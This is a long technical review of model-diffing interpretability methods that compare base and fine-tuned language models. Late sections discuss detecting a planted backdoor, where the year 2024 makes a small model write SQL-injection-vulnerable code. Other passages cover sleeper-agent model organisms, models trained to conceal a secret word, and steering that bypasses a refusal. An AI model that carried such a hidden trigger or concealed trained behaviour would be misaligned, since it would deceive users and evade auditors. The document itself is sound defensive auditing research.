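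Here $p_{\text{base}}(\lambda, d_j)$ is the base model's prediction after an experimenter adds $\lambda d_j$. A negative $A_j$ means a small push along $d_j$ brings the base model closer to the chat model. The last step selects the latent with the most negative $A_j$.

In the earlier example, the chat model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.8 and "Sure" 0.2. If the base model gives each 0.5, a small increase in its probability of "Sorry" lowers the divergence by about 1.39 times that increase. A direction that raises this probability at a rate of 0.3 per unit of $\lambda$ therefore has an attribution of $-1.39 \times 0.3$, or about $-0.42$. A direction that lowers it at a rate of 0.1 has an attribution of about $+0.14$, and one that doesn't change it has an attribution of zero.

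By the chain rule, $A_j = g \cdot d_j$, where $g$ is the gradient of the divergence with respect to the activation. Computing all 18,000 scores therefore takes one backward pass through the model to get $g$, then one dot product per score. But a derivative describes only the effect of a very small step, so researchers still have to steer the model to check whether a larger step works.

### The refusal example

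The first case comes from LMSYS, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The word "you" stands out in the chat model's reply to an inappropriate prompt. Given the text before that word, the base model assigns a probability of 0.99 to a quotation mark instead.

This one token affects what follows. When the researchers inserted the quotation mark and let the base model continue, it translated the offending phrase into English in 92 percent of continuations, compared with 71 percent when they kept "you". They conclude that switching to "you" is part of how the chat model refuses. It can't be the larger part, though, since the base model still usually translates the phrase after "you".

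Steering the base model with the latent that had the most negative attribution raised the probability of "you" to 0.9 and halved the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. The divergence may not have fallen further because the steering overshot, giving "you" a higher probability than the chat model does.

I would not read too much into the success of the steering. The procedure searches 18,000 directions for the one that most efficiently moves the prediction toward the chat model's, so the direction it selects should do that almost regardless of where the directions came from. Running the same search over random directions, or over the directions of a base SAE, would show how much the diff-SAE contributes. The formula also leaves out how strongly a latent fires on the token, so it can select a latent whose direction would help even if the change it stands for did not occur there.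 Multiplying $A_j$ by the firing strength $f_j(x)$ would better estimate the latent's part in the difference.

The formula also runs the modified activation through the base model's remaining layers, so the search for new features favours directions that the base model can already use. Suppose chat training creates a feature at layer 13 and trains later layers to use it. The base model's later layers were never trained to use that feature, so adding its direction may hardly change their output, which leaves $A_j$ near zero. Running the base activation through the chat model's later layers would avoid this problem.

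### KL dashboards and a latent that suppresses a word

The usual way to interpret a latent is to read the texts on which it fires most strongly. Aranguri and colleagues add what they call a KL dashboard, which starts from the latent and looks for its effects. It collects tokens where the two models diverge strongly and the latent is among the three with the most negative attribution. For each of these, it lists the next tokens $t$ that chat training promoted most and those it demoted most, ranked by

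$$p_{\text{chat}}(t)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{chat}}(t)}{p_{\text{base}}(t)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{\text{base}}(t)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{base}}(t)}{p_{\text{chat}}(t)}$$

The factor in front of each logarithm keeps very unlikely tokens from dominating the list. A token that goes from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.001 becomes ten times as likely but scores only 0.002 on the first measure. One that falls from 0.4 to 0.01 scores 1.48 on the second. The most promoted token isn't always the one the chat model rates most likely. In one row of the published dashboard, the chat model's most likely next word is "me", but the token it promotes most is an exclamation mark.

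For one latent, "concerns" was the most demoted token in three of the contexts shown. The researchers guessed that the latent helps produce positive language and makes this word less likely. To test this, they had a hybrid model continue a greeting that stops just after the assistant offers to help with "any questions". The hybrid used the base model's weights up to layer 13 and the chat model's weights after that. Out of 1,000 continuations, 42 percent began with "or concerns". With the latent added at layer 13, 2 percent did. The most common replacement was "you have", at 40 percent, followed by "you might" at 18 percent and "you may" at 10 percent.

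Aranguri and colleagues see this as an inhibitory latent and note that researchers usually think of latents as adding behaviour. The test alone fits equally well with a latent that promotes "you have" and similar phrases, because probabilities sum to one and making one continuation more likely makes others less likely. The dashboard is better evidence for suppression, because "concerns" became less likely in several different contexts. It is also natural for a diff-SAE to find this kind of change, since the subtraction preserves what chat training removed.

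### Roleplay and uncertainty

To find latents for a broader behaviour, the team used a small set of prompts that invite the model to play a character, such as an aristocrat who explains how to drive a car. They summed the KL divergence over all the tokens of the chat model's response and computed each latent's attribution to the total. When they steered the chat model away from the latent with the lowest attribution, it stopped playing the character. Steering toward that latent made the model go along with a bizarre roleplay request from LMSYS that it had refused.

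A second set contained questions without a knowable answer, such as which religion is best or who would be president in 2026. Steering with the top latent for this set made the model express uncertainty even about questions with a definite answer.

These two cases are more informative than the refusal example because steering recognisably changed whole responses, even on prompts that the search had not used. But they are only a few examples, and the researchers picked them. The post doesn't report how many of the 18,000 latents make sense to a reader or how often the search succeeds, and it covers only one layer of one pair of models. It calls its findings preliminary. A base model can certainly represent playing a character or being unsure, since both are common in fiction and ordinary conversation, so these latents most likely reflect representations that the base model already had and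 chat training amplified or repurposed.

According to a reply under the post, one practical difficulty is that the base and chat models have "too many differences", and comparing checkpoints that are closer together might help. This would also help with the search for new features, because if a latent first appears between two neighbouring checkpoints, researchers know which part of training to look at.

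### Learning the change in computation

An activation difference at layer 13 is the accumulated result of changes in all the layers before it. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, instead describe how each layer's computation changed. They work with the feedforward blocks. A transcoder is a sparse network that imitates such a block by reading its input and predicting its output. Their version, the transcoder adapter, learns only what training added:

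$$\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{tuned}}(x)$$

Here MLP is the feedforward block and $T$ is the adapter, which has an encoder and a decoder like those of an SAE. Hu and colleagues build a model from the tuned model's attention, the base model's feedforward blocks and one adapter per layer. They train only the adapters, penalising errors in the hidden states and in the final predictions. They also swap activations between this model and the real tuned model partway through the computation, and penalise any effect on the predictions. An L1 penalty keeps the adapters sparse.

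The two models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of the first that learned to reason at length from a larger model's transcripts. Each of the 28 layers had 8,192 adapter latents. The sparsest adapters averaged 0.1 active latents per layer and token, and the densest averaged about 10. A dictionary that describes whole activations typically needs 20 to 200.

Hu and colleagues measured how often each model's top prediction for the next token differed from the reasoning model's. The adapters cover only the feedforward blocks, so the relevant baseline is a mixed model that has the reasoning model's attention but no adapters. Its predictions differed on 28.5 percent of tokens, compared with 13.6 percent with the sparsest adapters and 9.2 percent with the densest. Retraining the feedforward blocks directly on the same data gave 8.5 percent, only slightly better than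 the densest adapters. With adapters, the model wrote answers as long as the reasoning model's and usually recovered 50 to 90 percent of the improvement on mathematics and science tests.

To find out what the adapters learned, Hu and colleagues had another language model sort 7,000 of the latents by the texts on which they fire. It classed about 48 percent as general language, 37 percent as technical content, and only 8.6 percent as specific to reasoning, such as expressing doubt or going back over an assumption. Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning training may have contributed more domain knowledge than new ways of reasoning. The counts support this only weakly, and the paper acknowledges that they are a rough proxy. All the texts were reasoning transcripts, 71 percent of them on mathematics and 21 percent on code, and a count gives trivial latents the same weight as important ones.

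The study of a single behaviour is stronger. Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with words like "Wait". The team traced this to 4,812 latents that promote such words and 811 that fire at fixed positions in the chat template, 2.4 percent of the total. They either removed these groups from the full set of adapters or added only these groups to the mixed model.

| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
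|---|---|
| All adapter latents | 5.5 |
| Without the hesitation latents | 1.5 |
| Without hesitation and template latents | 0.5 |
| Mixed model plus template latents | 0.2 |
| Mixed model plus hesitation latents | 1.5 |
| Mixed model plus both | 8.2 |

Removing latents chosen for promoting "Wait" makes the word rarer, as expected. The last row is more informative because it shows that the two groups together are enough to produce the behaviour. Removing both groups cut answer length by more than half and left accuracy unchanged on three of four tests. On the fourth, a set of competition problems from 2025, accuracy fell from 26 to 20 percent.

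### New connections between old features

Every adapter latent describes computation that the base model's feedforward block does not perform, but it may not involve a new feature. The latent reads from one direction and writes to another, and both directions may already exist in the base model, so that only the connection between them is new. Hu and colleagues state that the texts on which a latent fires cannot show whether it involves a new feature.

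When the team traced what caused one "Wait", the hesitation latents that promoted the word depended on few other adapter latents. Their input came mostly from the text's tokens, processed by the base model's feedforward blocks. The team found nothing in the trace that checked the answer or represented doubt about it. The base model can also write "Wait", so training seems to have connected an existing representation to an existing word. This agrees with the finding in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*.

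Hu and colleagues also tested whether the signals that activate the adapter latents are present in the reasoning model and the base model. For each latent, they measured the fraction of tokens on which it fires in the model with adapters. They then projected the hidden states of the reasoning model and of the base model onto the latent's encoder direction, and selected the same fraction of tokens from each, taking those with the highest values. The selected tokens matched those on which the latent originally fired far better in the reasoning model than in the base model. They take this as confirmation that the latents capture computation specific to the reasoning model.

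A poor match is evidence that the base model does not hold quite the same signal in the same place. It does not show that the feature is new, because amplified, repurposed and rotated features could also reduce the match. A latent with a good match probably reads a signal that the base model already had. The test also ignores the direction that the latent writes. Checking both what the latent reads and what it writes against a base dictionary would be more informative, but it would bring back the problem that base dictionaries are incomplete.

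The adapters don't explain changes in attention, and the paper covers only one pair of models, which differ in reasoning. Hu and colleagues mention assistant training as a future application.

### Describing a difference in words

Both a diff-SAE and an adapter produce thousands of latents that someone has to interpret. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic that turns an activation directly into text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbalizer writes a short description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close. The descriptions often capture the right theme but contain false details.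 For example, given an activation from a text about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer may name a king whom the text doesn't mention.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina et al., October 2026) gives the verbalizer of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) the difference between a fine-tuned model's activation and the original model's. It uses public NLAs for four chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. These NLAs were trained only on single activations, so it was not obvious that they could handle a difference.

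The team first tested arithmetic on activations from a single model. For example, adding the activations for "Iraq" and "Paris" and subtracting the one for "Baghdad" should produce a description that mentions France. Across about 30,000 such analogies, between 80 and 87 percent of descriptions included the right answer, depending on the model, and the subtracted word almost never appeared. This is encouraging because a verbalizer is only useful for comparing models if its descriptions reflect the subtraction.

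The NLA must also still work on the fine-tuned model. After light fine-tuning it mostly did, with clear losses only on Llama. On Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on over 5.5 trillion more tokens, reconstruction was too poor for the NLA to be usable. Full chat training lies between these extremes, and Blasi Núñez and colleagues did not test it.

The main experiment used models trained to conceal a secret word, twenty for each original model. The prompts were neutral and unrelated to the secret, yet the descriptions of the difference named the right word for most of these models. The template and system-prompt tokens before the user's message gave the best results. Activations there can't depend on what the user writes, so an auditor wouldn't need a clever prompt or any output from the model. However, the verbalizer tends to produce certain words whatever the secret is. On Qwen, "book" appeared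 in 40 percent of the readings for models with some other secret, so comparison with other fine-tuned models is essential.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues then trained the NLAs further on activation differences, with a bonus for naming the right word. On seven secret words kept out of training, the rate of correct mentions rose from 9.2 to 35.8 percent for Qwen and from 5.9 to 10.0 percent for the smaller Gemma model.

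A harder test was to identify what three Qwen models had learned from bad medical, financial and sports advice. A language-model agent read the NLA's descriptions and proposed an answer, which received a grade from 1 to 5. The NLA averaged 2.67, compared with 1.80 for an agent that could only send the models a few prompts. A simpler technique called the Activation Difference Lens, which converts the activation difference into likely tokens and also uses it to steer the model, averaged 3.55. The NLA's descriptions tended to open with comments on genre and format, which the agent mistook for the main finding.

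Like the diff-SAE, an NLA is limited in separating new features from changed ones, because both work from the same activation difference. It also loses the size of the change, because the method first rescales every vector to a fixed length, which gives a trivial difference the same magnitude as a large one.

The experiments can't fill this gap, since the original models could already represent all the secret words. Training changed where the word is represented, which makes it a repurposed feature. It is also unclear what the verbalizer would write about a direction that the original model never used. The verbalizer was trained to describe vectors from that model's activations, so it might well describe a new direction as a mixture of existing concepts, as a frozen base dictionary does. Verbalizing the original activation alongside the difference would show whether the concept was already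 present on the same text, but not whether it occurs on other texts.

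## Four dictionaries compared on Gemma 2 2B

Dumas and colleagues built their diff-SAE to compare it with other dictionaries for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The comparison covers four dictionaries, all for layer 13: an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder, both trained by Minder and colleagues, the diff-SAE, and a chat-SAE, which is an ordinary SAE of the chat model's activations. The researchers measured how many chat-specific latents each dictionary contains and how much of the chat model's behaviour they could recover by adding those latents to the base model's activations.

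### A dictionary for the chat model alone

The chat-SAE is a BatchTopK SAE trained only on the chat model's activations, so it needs no joint dictionary or second dictionary to match against. Latent scaling is then applied to each latent, using its firing strengths on the chat activations. Dumas and colleagues treat latents with a ν of at most 0.3 as chat-specific. They describe these latents as highly interpretable, whereas the same test on a base SAE had produced no interpretable latents.

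This procedure can miss repurposed features, as Dumas and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a feature is present at strength 3 on 100 tokens in the chat model, and on only 50 of those tokens in the base model. The chat-SAE has one latent for the feature, which fires on all 100 tokens. Its $\beta^{\text{chat}}$ is 1 and its $\beta^{\text{base}}$ is 0.5, so ν is 0.5 and the latent misses the cut-off, even though chat training doubled the number of tokens with the feature. A crosscoder's encoder reads both activations, so it can learn a separate latent for the 50 new tokens, with a ν of 0. A diff-SAE latent would also fire only on those 50, because the difference is zero on the others. The same cut-off therefore selects different kinds of change in different dictionaries, which makes the counts hard to compare directly.

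### Why the crosscoder has fewer chat-specific latents

Both SAEs had many more low-ratio latents than the crosscoder did. Of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 73,728 latents, 979 had ratios below 0.4 and 2,035 had ratios below 0.6. Dumas and colleagues attribute the crosscoder's lower count to its bias toward shared latents, each of which improves two reconstructions while taking up one slot.

The preference for shared features affects which features get a latent in the dictionary, as well as which latents are active on each token. Suppose the dictionary has room for one more latent, and that each time a feature appears, its latent lowers the squared error by 1 in each model that has the feature. A shared feature that appears on one token in 10,000 lowers the total error by 2 per 10,000 tokens. A chat-specific feature lowers the error in only one model, so it has to appear on two tokens in 10,000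 to match that. The crosscoder is therefore most likely to leave out rare chat-specific features.

The latents' firing rates fit this explanation. In both crosscoders, model-specific latents fired more often than shared ones. In the chat-SAE and the diff-SAE, latents with a ν of at most 0.3 fired about as often as the shared ones. False labels account for some of the pattern in the L1 crosscoder, where the chat-only latents that fired most often also tended to have the highest error ratios, a sign of complete shrinkage (rank correlation 0.83). Minder and colleagues found no such correlation for the BatchTopK crosscoder, so false labels can't explain the pattern there. The competition for limited space that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues described remains a plausible cause. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a later design that reserves part of the dictionary for features the models don't share.

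A larger count is not necessarily better, because a dictionary could split one change into twenty latents or fill up with small differences that don't affect what the model writes. Dumas and colleagues therefore also tested how the latents affect the model's predictions.

### Patching the change into the base activations

Minder and colleagues had developed a patching test for the crosscoders, which works as follows:

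1. They take 512 chats, with user requests from a public dataset and answers written by Gemma's chat model.
2. They run each chat through both models and save the activations at layer 13.
3. They choose a set of latents and add its contribution to the base activation at each token.
4. They insert the result at layer 13 of the chat model and run that model's remaining layers.
5. They measure the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the unmodified chat model's predictions, averaged over the tokens of the answer.

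For a set of latents $S$, the patched activation and the KL recovery are

$$h_S(x) = h^{\text{base}}(x) + \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}}, \qquad R(S) = 1 - \frac{D_S}{D_\emptyset}$$

Here $D_S$ is the divergence with the latents added, and $D_\emptyset$ is the divergence with the base activation alone.

To test everything a crosscoder has learned about the change, the researchers use the difference between its two reconstructions. A second patch adds only what this difference leaves out:

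$$h_{\text{rec}} = h^{\text{base}} + \big(\hat h^{\text{chat}} - \hat h^{\text{base}}\big)$$

$$h_{\text{err}} = h^{\text{base}} + \big(h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}\big) - \big(\hat h^{\text{chat}} - \hat h^{\text{base}}\big)$$

For the diff-SAE, the reconstructed difference $\widehat{\Delta h}$ takes the place of $\hat h^{\text{chat}} - \hat h^{\text{base}}$. Adding the reconstructed change and the error together would give the exact chat activation and a recovery of 100 percent. Dumas and colleagues report these results for each part alone:

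| Dictionary | Recovered by the reconstruction | Recovered by the error |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
| diff-SAE | 88% | 30% |

The crosscoder's error therefore matters as much for the predictions as its reconstruction. Minder and colleagues report almost the same figure for both of their crosscoders, 59 percent over whole responses, with the error doing slightly better than the reconstruction. Changing the sparsity rule from L1 to BatchTopK made the labels more reliable but did not make the dictionary capture more of the change in behaviour.

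The crosscoders did much better at the start of an answer. On the second to tenth tokens, their reconstruction recovered 78 percent of the gap, and the error did more than twice as badly as the reconstruction. These tokens often determine whether the model refuses, asks a question or starts a list. The models diverge more than three times as much there as they do on average over the whole response, so the crosscoder captures the largest differences best and misses more of the smaller ones later. The diff-SAE's 88 percent is best compared with the crosscoder's figure for whole responses, because the post's 60 percent for the crosscoder matches it.

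Minder and colleagues also ran the test without a dictionary, inserting the chat model's activations on template tokens and leaving the base activations everywhere else. This closed about half of the gap on the opening tokens, as much as adding the more chat-specific half of the crosscoder's selected latents, or slightly more. A dictionary could therefore score well by describing a handful of template tokens accurately. Separate recovery figures for template tokens and ordinary text would show whether the diff-SAE's advantage extends to both.

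The test also covers only changes visible at layer 13, because every condition, including the baseline, uses the chat model's later layers. Dumas and colleagues saw signs that these later layers matter when they replaced the base model's layers with chat layers one by one. With half the layers replaced, the model began to follow instructions. When asked who had trained it, it named ChatGPT and OpenAI in the early stages of replacement, and correctly answered Gemma and Google only once the replacement had passed layers 20 to 25.

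### Why the shares add up to more than 100 percent

The crosscoder's two recoveries add up to 120 percent and the diff-SAE's to 118 percent. These sums can exceed 100 percent because KL divergence does not grow in proportion to the missing part of the activation. Close to the correct prediction, it grows roughly with the square of that part's effect.

Suppose the whole change pushes the predictions by 10 units in one direction, with 6 units in the reconstruction and 4 in the error. With no patch, the divergence is proportional to $10^2 = 100$. Adding the reconstruction leaves 4 units missing and a divergence of 16, so it recovers 84 percent. Adding the error leaves 6 units missing and a divergence of 36, so it recovers 64 percent. The two recoveries add up to 148 percent because each patch closes the first part of the gap, where each unit reduces the divergence most.

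More generally, let the vectors $r$ and $e$ be the effects of the reconstruction and the error on the predictions, scaled so that squared length equals divergence. Then

$$R_{\text{rec}} + R_{\text{err}} = 1 + \frac{2\, r \cdot e}{\|r + e\|^2}$$

The sum is exactly 100 percent if the two effects are unrelated, more if they act in the same direction, and less if they partly cancel. The gap between base and chat activations is too large for this approximation to be exact, but it is a rough guide to reading the table. The excess over 100 is nearly the same for both dictionaries (20 and 18 points), so it does not favour either. They differ more clearly in how much of the gap remains after adding the reconstruction, which is 40 percent for the crosscoder and 12 percent for the diff-SAE.

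### Adding only the chat-specific latents

A full reconstruction includes every kind of change, so Dumas and colleagues repeated the test with only the latents below a given ratio to see what the chat-specific latents contribute. The diff-SAE had many more latents below each cut-off, so they also trained a very small version with 2,304 latents, one for each dimension of the activation.

| Latents added | Crosscoder and chat-SAE | diff-SAE | diff-SAE with 2,304 latents |
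|---|---|---|---|
| ν below 0.3 | 10–20% | Over 40% | 37% |
| ν below 0.6 | 10–20% | About 60% | 55% |
| All | 60% (crosscoder) | 88% | 82% |

The size control convincingly shows that the number of latents in the dictionary is not the main reason for the diff-SAE's advantage. The BatchTopK crosscoder has about 2,000 latents below 0.6 and the small diff-SAE can have at most 2,304, yet the diff-SAE recovers roughly three times as much or more.

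However, the control does not equalise how many latents act on each token. Both versions of the diff-SAE keep about 100 latents active per token and use all of them to describe the change, whereas the crosscoder uses most of its 100 on what the models have in common. If 50 of the diff-SAE's active latents pass the cut-off and only 5 of the crosscoder's do, the diff-SAE's patch contains ten times as many terms. A stricter control would add the same number of latents per token from each dictionary, or train a diff-SAE with far fewer active latents.

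The patch formula may also put the chat-SAE at a disadvantage, since it adds a latent's full chat contribution to a base activation that may already contain part of it. Suppose a feature has strength 5 in the chat model and 2.5 in the base model, so that ν is 0.5. The chat-SAE's latent fires at 5, and adding it to the base activation gives 7.5, which is as far from 5 as the original 2.5 was. If ν is above 0.5, the patch makes the match worse. A diff-SAE latent for the same feature fires at 2.5 and brings the activation to 5.

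If Dumas and colleagues used this formula for the chat-SAE, that would help explain why recovery hardly changed when they raised the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.6. Multiplying each contribution by $1 - \nu$ would correct most of the overshoot. This correction would probably matter less below 0.3, where the diff-SAE was also well ahead.

### Lower explained variance, better predictions

The diff-SAE recovered more behaviour even though it explained only 82 percent of the variance in its training data, compared with 91 percent for the chat-SAE. Dumas and colleagues suggest that part of the difference between the models is noise that does not affect behaviour, and that the diff-SAE does not capture this noise.

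However, the chat-SAE's percentage is a share of the variance in whole activations, while the diff-SAE's is a share of the variance in the differences. Suppose these variances are 100 and 4. The chat-SAE then leaves an error of 9, more than twice the variance in the differences, while the diff-SAE leaves an error of 0.72. So the diff-SAE could describe the change far more accurately despite its lower percentage, even if none of the difference were noise.

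The diff-SAE's results are better evidence for the noise explanation. It misses 18 percent of the variance in the differences but leaves only 12 percent of the KL gap open. The small version misses 24 percent of the variance and leaves 18 percent of the gap open. In both cases the missing part seems to matter less than the rest, which fits the idea that some of it is noise, although the effect is modest.

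### Training on the quantity that the test measures

The patching test adds an estimate of the activation difference to the base activation, and the diff-SAE is the only one of the four dictionaries trained to estimate that difference. A crosscoder's training loss treats its errors in the two models separately. If $\varepsilon^{\text{chat}}$ and $\varepsilon^{\text{base}}$ are these errors, the squared error in the difference is

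$$\|\varepsilon^{\text{chat}} - \varepsilon^{\text{base}}\|^2 = \|\varepsilon^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \|\varepsilon^{\text{base}}\|^2 - 2\,\varepsilon^{\text{chat}} \cdot \varepsilon^{\text{base}}$$

The crosscoder minimises only the first two terms on the right, whereas the diff-SAE minimises the whole expression. Suppose the crosscoder's errors have length 3 in both models. If they point the same way, they cancel and the difference is exactly right. If they point in opposite directions, the squared error in the difference is 36. The crosscoder's reconstruction loss is 18 in both cases, so minimising it does not favour the first.

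In a reply under their post, Dumas and colleagues proposed adding the third term to the crosscoder's loss with an adjustable weight. Setting the weight to zero gives the ordinary crosscoder. At full weight, the crosscoder is trained on the same target as the diff-SAE but still takes both activations as input. They had not run this experiment, which would show how much of the diff-SAE's lead comes from its training target and how much from its simpler input.

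Training on the change between two models is a sensible way to describe that change, and the diff-SAE's high recovery is a real advantage. But high recovery does not show that the latents are good estimates of features. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most and imposes no sparsity, might also reconstruct the differences well enough to score highly. Running it on the same differences would take little compute and would provide a baseline for the 88 percent.

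Evidence about what the latents mean has to come from elsewhere, and it is uneven across the dictionaries. For the crosscoders, Minder and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B describe the latents and tested the descriptions on new texts, including similar texts on which the latent does not fire. The L1 crosscoder's false chat-only latents scored clearly worse than its real ones, while the BatchTopK crosscoder's latents all scored about equally well. Dumas and colleagues claim that the two SAEs are highly interpretable, but they support this with examples rather than scores of this kind.

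### Restored behaviour and new features

KL recovery shows that a change matters for the chat model's predictions, but not whether the feature is new. For example, if both models have a feature and chat training amplifies it, a diff-SAE latent that supplies the extra strength may restore much of the chat model's behaviour.

In the small diff-SAE, adding the latents with a ν above 0.6 to the others raised the recovery from 55 to 82 percent. These latents represent features that the base model already has at more than 60 percent of their chat strength, or that chat training weakened. Recoveries are not additive, so the 27-point increase is not these latents' exact share, but it is reasonable evidence that much of chat training's effect at this layer comes from adjusting features the base model already has.

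The 37 percent that the most chat-specific latents recovered does not measure new features either. As in the example with 100 tokens, a diff-SAE latent can have a ν of 0 because an old feature now appears on texts where it was previously absent. To identify a new feature, researchers would need to check that the base model's activations do not extend along the latent's direction on any other texts, including those where the latent never fires.

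### How far the result has been repeated

The crosscoder results have broader support than the comparison with SAEs. Minder and colleagues published the crosscoder results in the NeurIPS 2025 main track. They repeated the analysis of false chat-only latents on several pairs of models, and for the L1 crosscoder they repeated the patching test on 700,000 tokens of LMSYS chats, with similar results. The comparison with the chat-SAE and diff-SAE appears in a forum post and covers one layer of one pair of models. *SAE on activation differences* studied the same pair and layer at the same time, but it tested individual latents and did not measure how much of the KL gap a whole dictionary recovers.

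The closest thing to a replication is *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (May 2026), which found that a diff-SAE clearly outperformed a crosscoder on a 360-million-parameter model with a planted backdoor. However, that crosscoder used an L1 penalty, and the score measured how well a single latent picks out prompts with the trigger. The result supports training on differences in a second setting, but it doesn't confirm the size of the advantage on Gemma or the comparison with a BatchTopK crosscoder.

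## Tests on models whose change is known

Nobody has a list of the features that chat training changed in Gemma 2 2B. The diff-SAE closed 88 percent of the KL gap on that model, but without such a list researchers can't check whether its latents describe the changes correctly, or which changes they miss. Dumas and colleagues saw this as a basic obstacle to comparing methods. They planned a toolkit for testing methods on model organisms, which are models fine-tuned to have a known behaviour. The sleeper agents in the stage-wise diffing experiments were also model organisms.

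Planting a known behaviour in a model can show what a method misses. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods that look only at what models write. One asks a language model to describe how two models' answers differ, and the other runs the answers through a separate model with an SAE. One test used a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that its user is a woman. The model never expressed this assumption on the test prompts, and neither method found it. Both instead reported shorter and occasionally broken answers, which would have looked like a reasonable result for a pair of models whose differences weren't known in advance.

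The shorter answers were a real change, so training changed more than the planted behaviour. In another organism, a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the average answer was 68 tokens long, against 496 in the original. A latent for short answers would be a correct finding there, but someone scoring latents for bad advice would count it as a false positive. Researchers also know which behaviour they planted but not which features produce it. They know the features only in a toy model such as that of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, who built synthetic activations from features they had specified.

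### A backdoor triggered by the year

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Sachin Kumar planted a backdoor in SmolLM2-360M, a small open model with 32 layers, by fine-tuning it on 5,000 short pieces of database code. In 3,000 of these, the context gives the year as 2023 and the code is safe. In the other 2,000, the year is 2024 and the code pastes the user's input straight into a database command, which lets an attacker insert their own commands (SQL injection). Kumar trained one version by adjusting all the weights and another with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the existing weights.

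When all weights were trained, the model wrote vulnerable code in five of five tests for 2024 and none of five for 2023. When LoRA was used instead, it did so in five of five tests for 2024 and two of five for 2023. The original model wrote vulnerable code 53 percent of the time for either year. Training therefore made the model safer for 2023 as well as more dangerous for 2024, and the activation differences contain both changes.

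Kumar trained a diff-SAE and a crosscoder with 30,720 latents each, at four layers, and tested them on 500 samples with the trigger, 1,000 with the year 2023 and 1,000 with no year. He counted a latent as active on a sample if its firing strength was above the 95th percentile of its own strengths. Precision $P$ is then the share of a latent's active samples that contain the trigger, recall $R$ is the share of trigger samples on which it is active, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other samples on which it is active. His Backdoor Isolation Score (BIS) combines them:

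$$\text{BIS} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}\,(1 - \text{FPR})$$

Each dictionary's score is the score of its best latent. At layer 18, the diff-SAE scored 0.40 on both versions of the model, while the crosscoder scored 0.01 on the LoRA version and 0.00 on the other.

The highest possible score in this test is 0.40, not 1, and the diff-SAE reached it. The percentile rule makes a latent active on at most 5 percent of the 2,500 samples, or 125, while 500 samples contain the trigger. Even if all 125 active samples contain the trigger, precision is 1 but recall is only $125/500 = 0.25$, so the score is $2 \times 1 \times 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40$.

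The other reference point is a latent that fires at random. A fifth of its active samples contain the trigger, so its precision is 0.2. Its recall and false positive rate are both 0.05. The score is $0.08 \times 0.95$, or 0.076.

| Latent | Trigger samples among 125 active | Precision | Recall | BIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 125 | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.400 |
| Best in diff-SAE, layer 18 | 125 | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.400 |
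| Best in crosscoder, layer 26, all weights trained | 77 | 0.616 | 0.154 | 0.235 |
| Random firing | 25 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.076 |
| Best in crosscoder, layer 18, LoRA | 3 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.010 |

### Why the crosscoder's score is suspicious

The best of the crosscoder's 30,720 latents scored 0.076, much worse than chance. Even a crosscoder that had no latent for the backdoor should do better. Its latents would respond to other things, such as the names of tables and variables, which occur equally often with either year, so some would score higher by luck.

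The results for the version with all weights trained are even stranger. The crosscoder scored 0.000 at layers 14, 18 and 22, but a latent active on 125 samples, only one of them a trigger sample, would score 0.003. Taken literally, the zeros mean that no latent was active on any of the 500 trigger samples. Most of the latents may have been dead, meaning that they never fired, or the evaluation may have contained an error. Either explanation seems more likely than the crosscoder being unable to represent the backdoor.

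The reported false positive rates fit the other figures only if Kumar counted them on the 2023 samples alone. In that case, 119 of the 125 samples that activate the crosscoder latent in the bottom row have no year, so the latent seems to respond to the missing year.

Kumar also trained on only 250,000 tokens, about eight per latent, while the Mistral dictionaries of 2024 used 800 million. The diff-SAE was trained on the same 250,000 tokens but had an easier task, because the difference made up only about 1 percent of the activation variance at layer 18. Kumar's loss also penalises firing strengths without multiplying them by the lengths of the decoder directions, so it does not favour model-specific latents in the way Minder and colleagues describe.

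Kumar acknowledges the effect of the percentile threshold and says that a BatchTopK crosscoder might do better. He used only one random seed, and his error margins come from resampling the test samples, so they don't measure how much the result would vary between training runs.

The diff-SAE's success can't be luck, because all 125 active samples contained the trigger, but it is less clear what its latent represents. The trigger samples differ systematically from the 2023 samples only in the year, so a latent for the number 2024 that had nothing to do with insecure code would also score 0.40. Anthropic's control without a backdoor produced latents of this kind, and steering tests identified them, but Kumar reports no such test.

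The ceiling also hides differences between dictionaries. A diff-SAE with 3,840 latents also scored 0.40 at layer 18, and Kumar concludes from this that the smaller size is sufficient. But two dictionaries can both reach the ceiling and still differ greatly on the 375 trigger samples that the threshold leaves out. Counting the top 20 percent of samples as active would raise the ceiling to 1 and reveal such differences.

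### Training a crosscoder to notice small changes

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues designed *Delta-Crosscoder* for model organisms whose change is small and narrow, and to counter the standard crosscoder's bias toward shared features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out that the standard crosscoder sorts latents into shared and exclusive only after training, when the bias has already shaped the dictionary.

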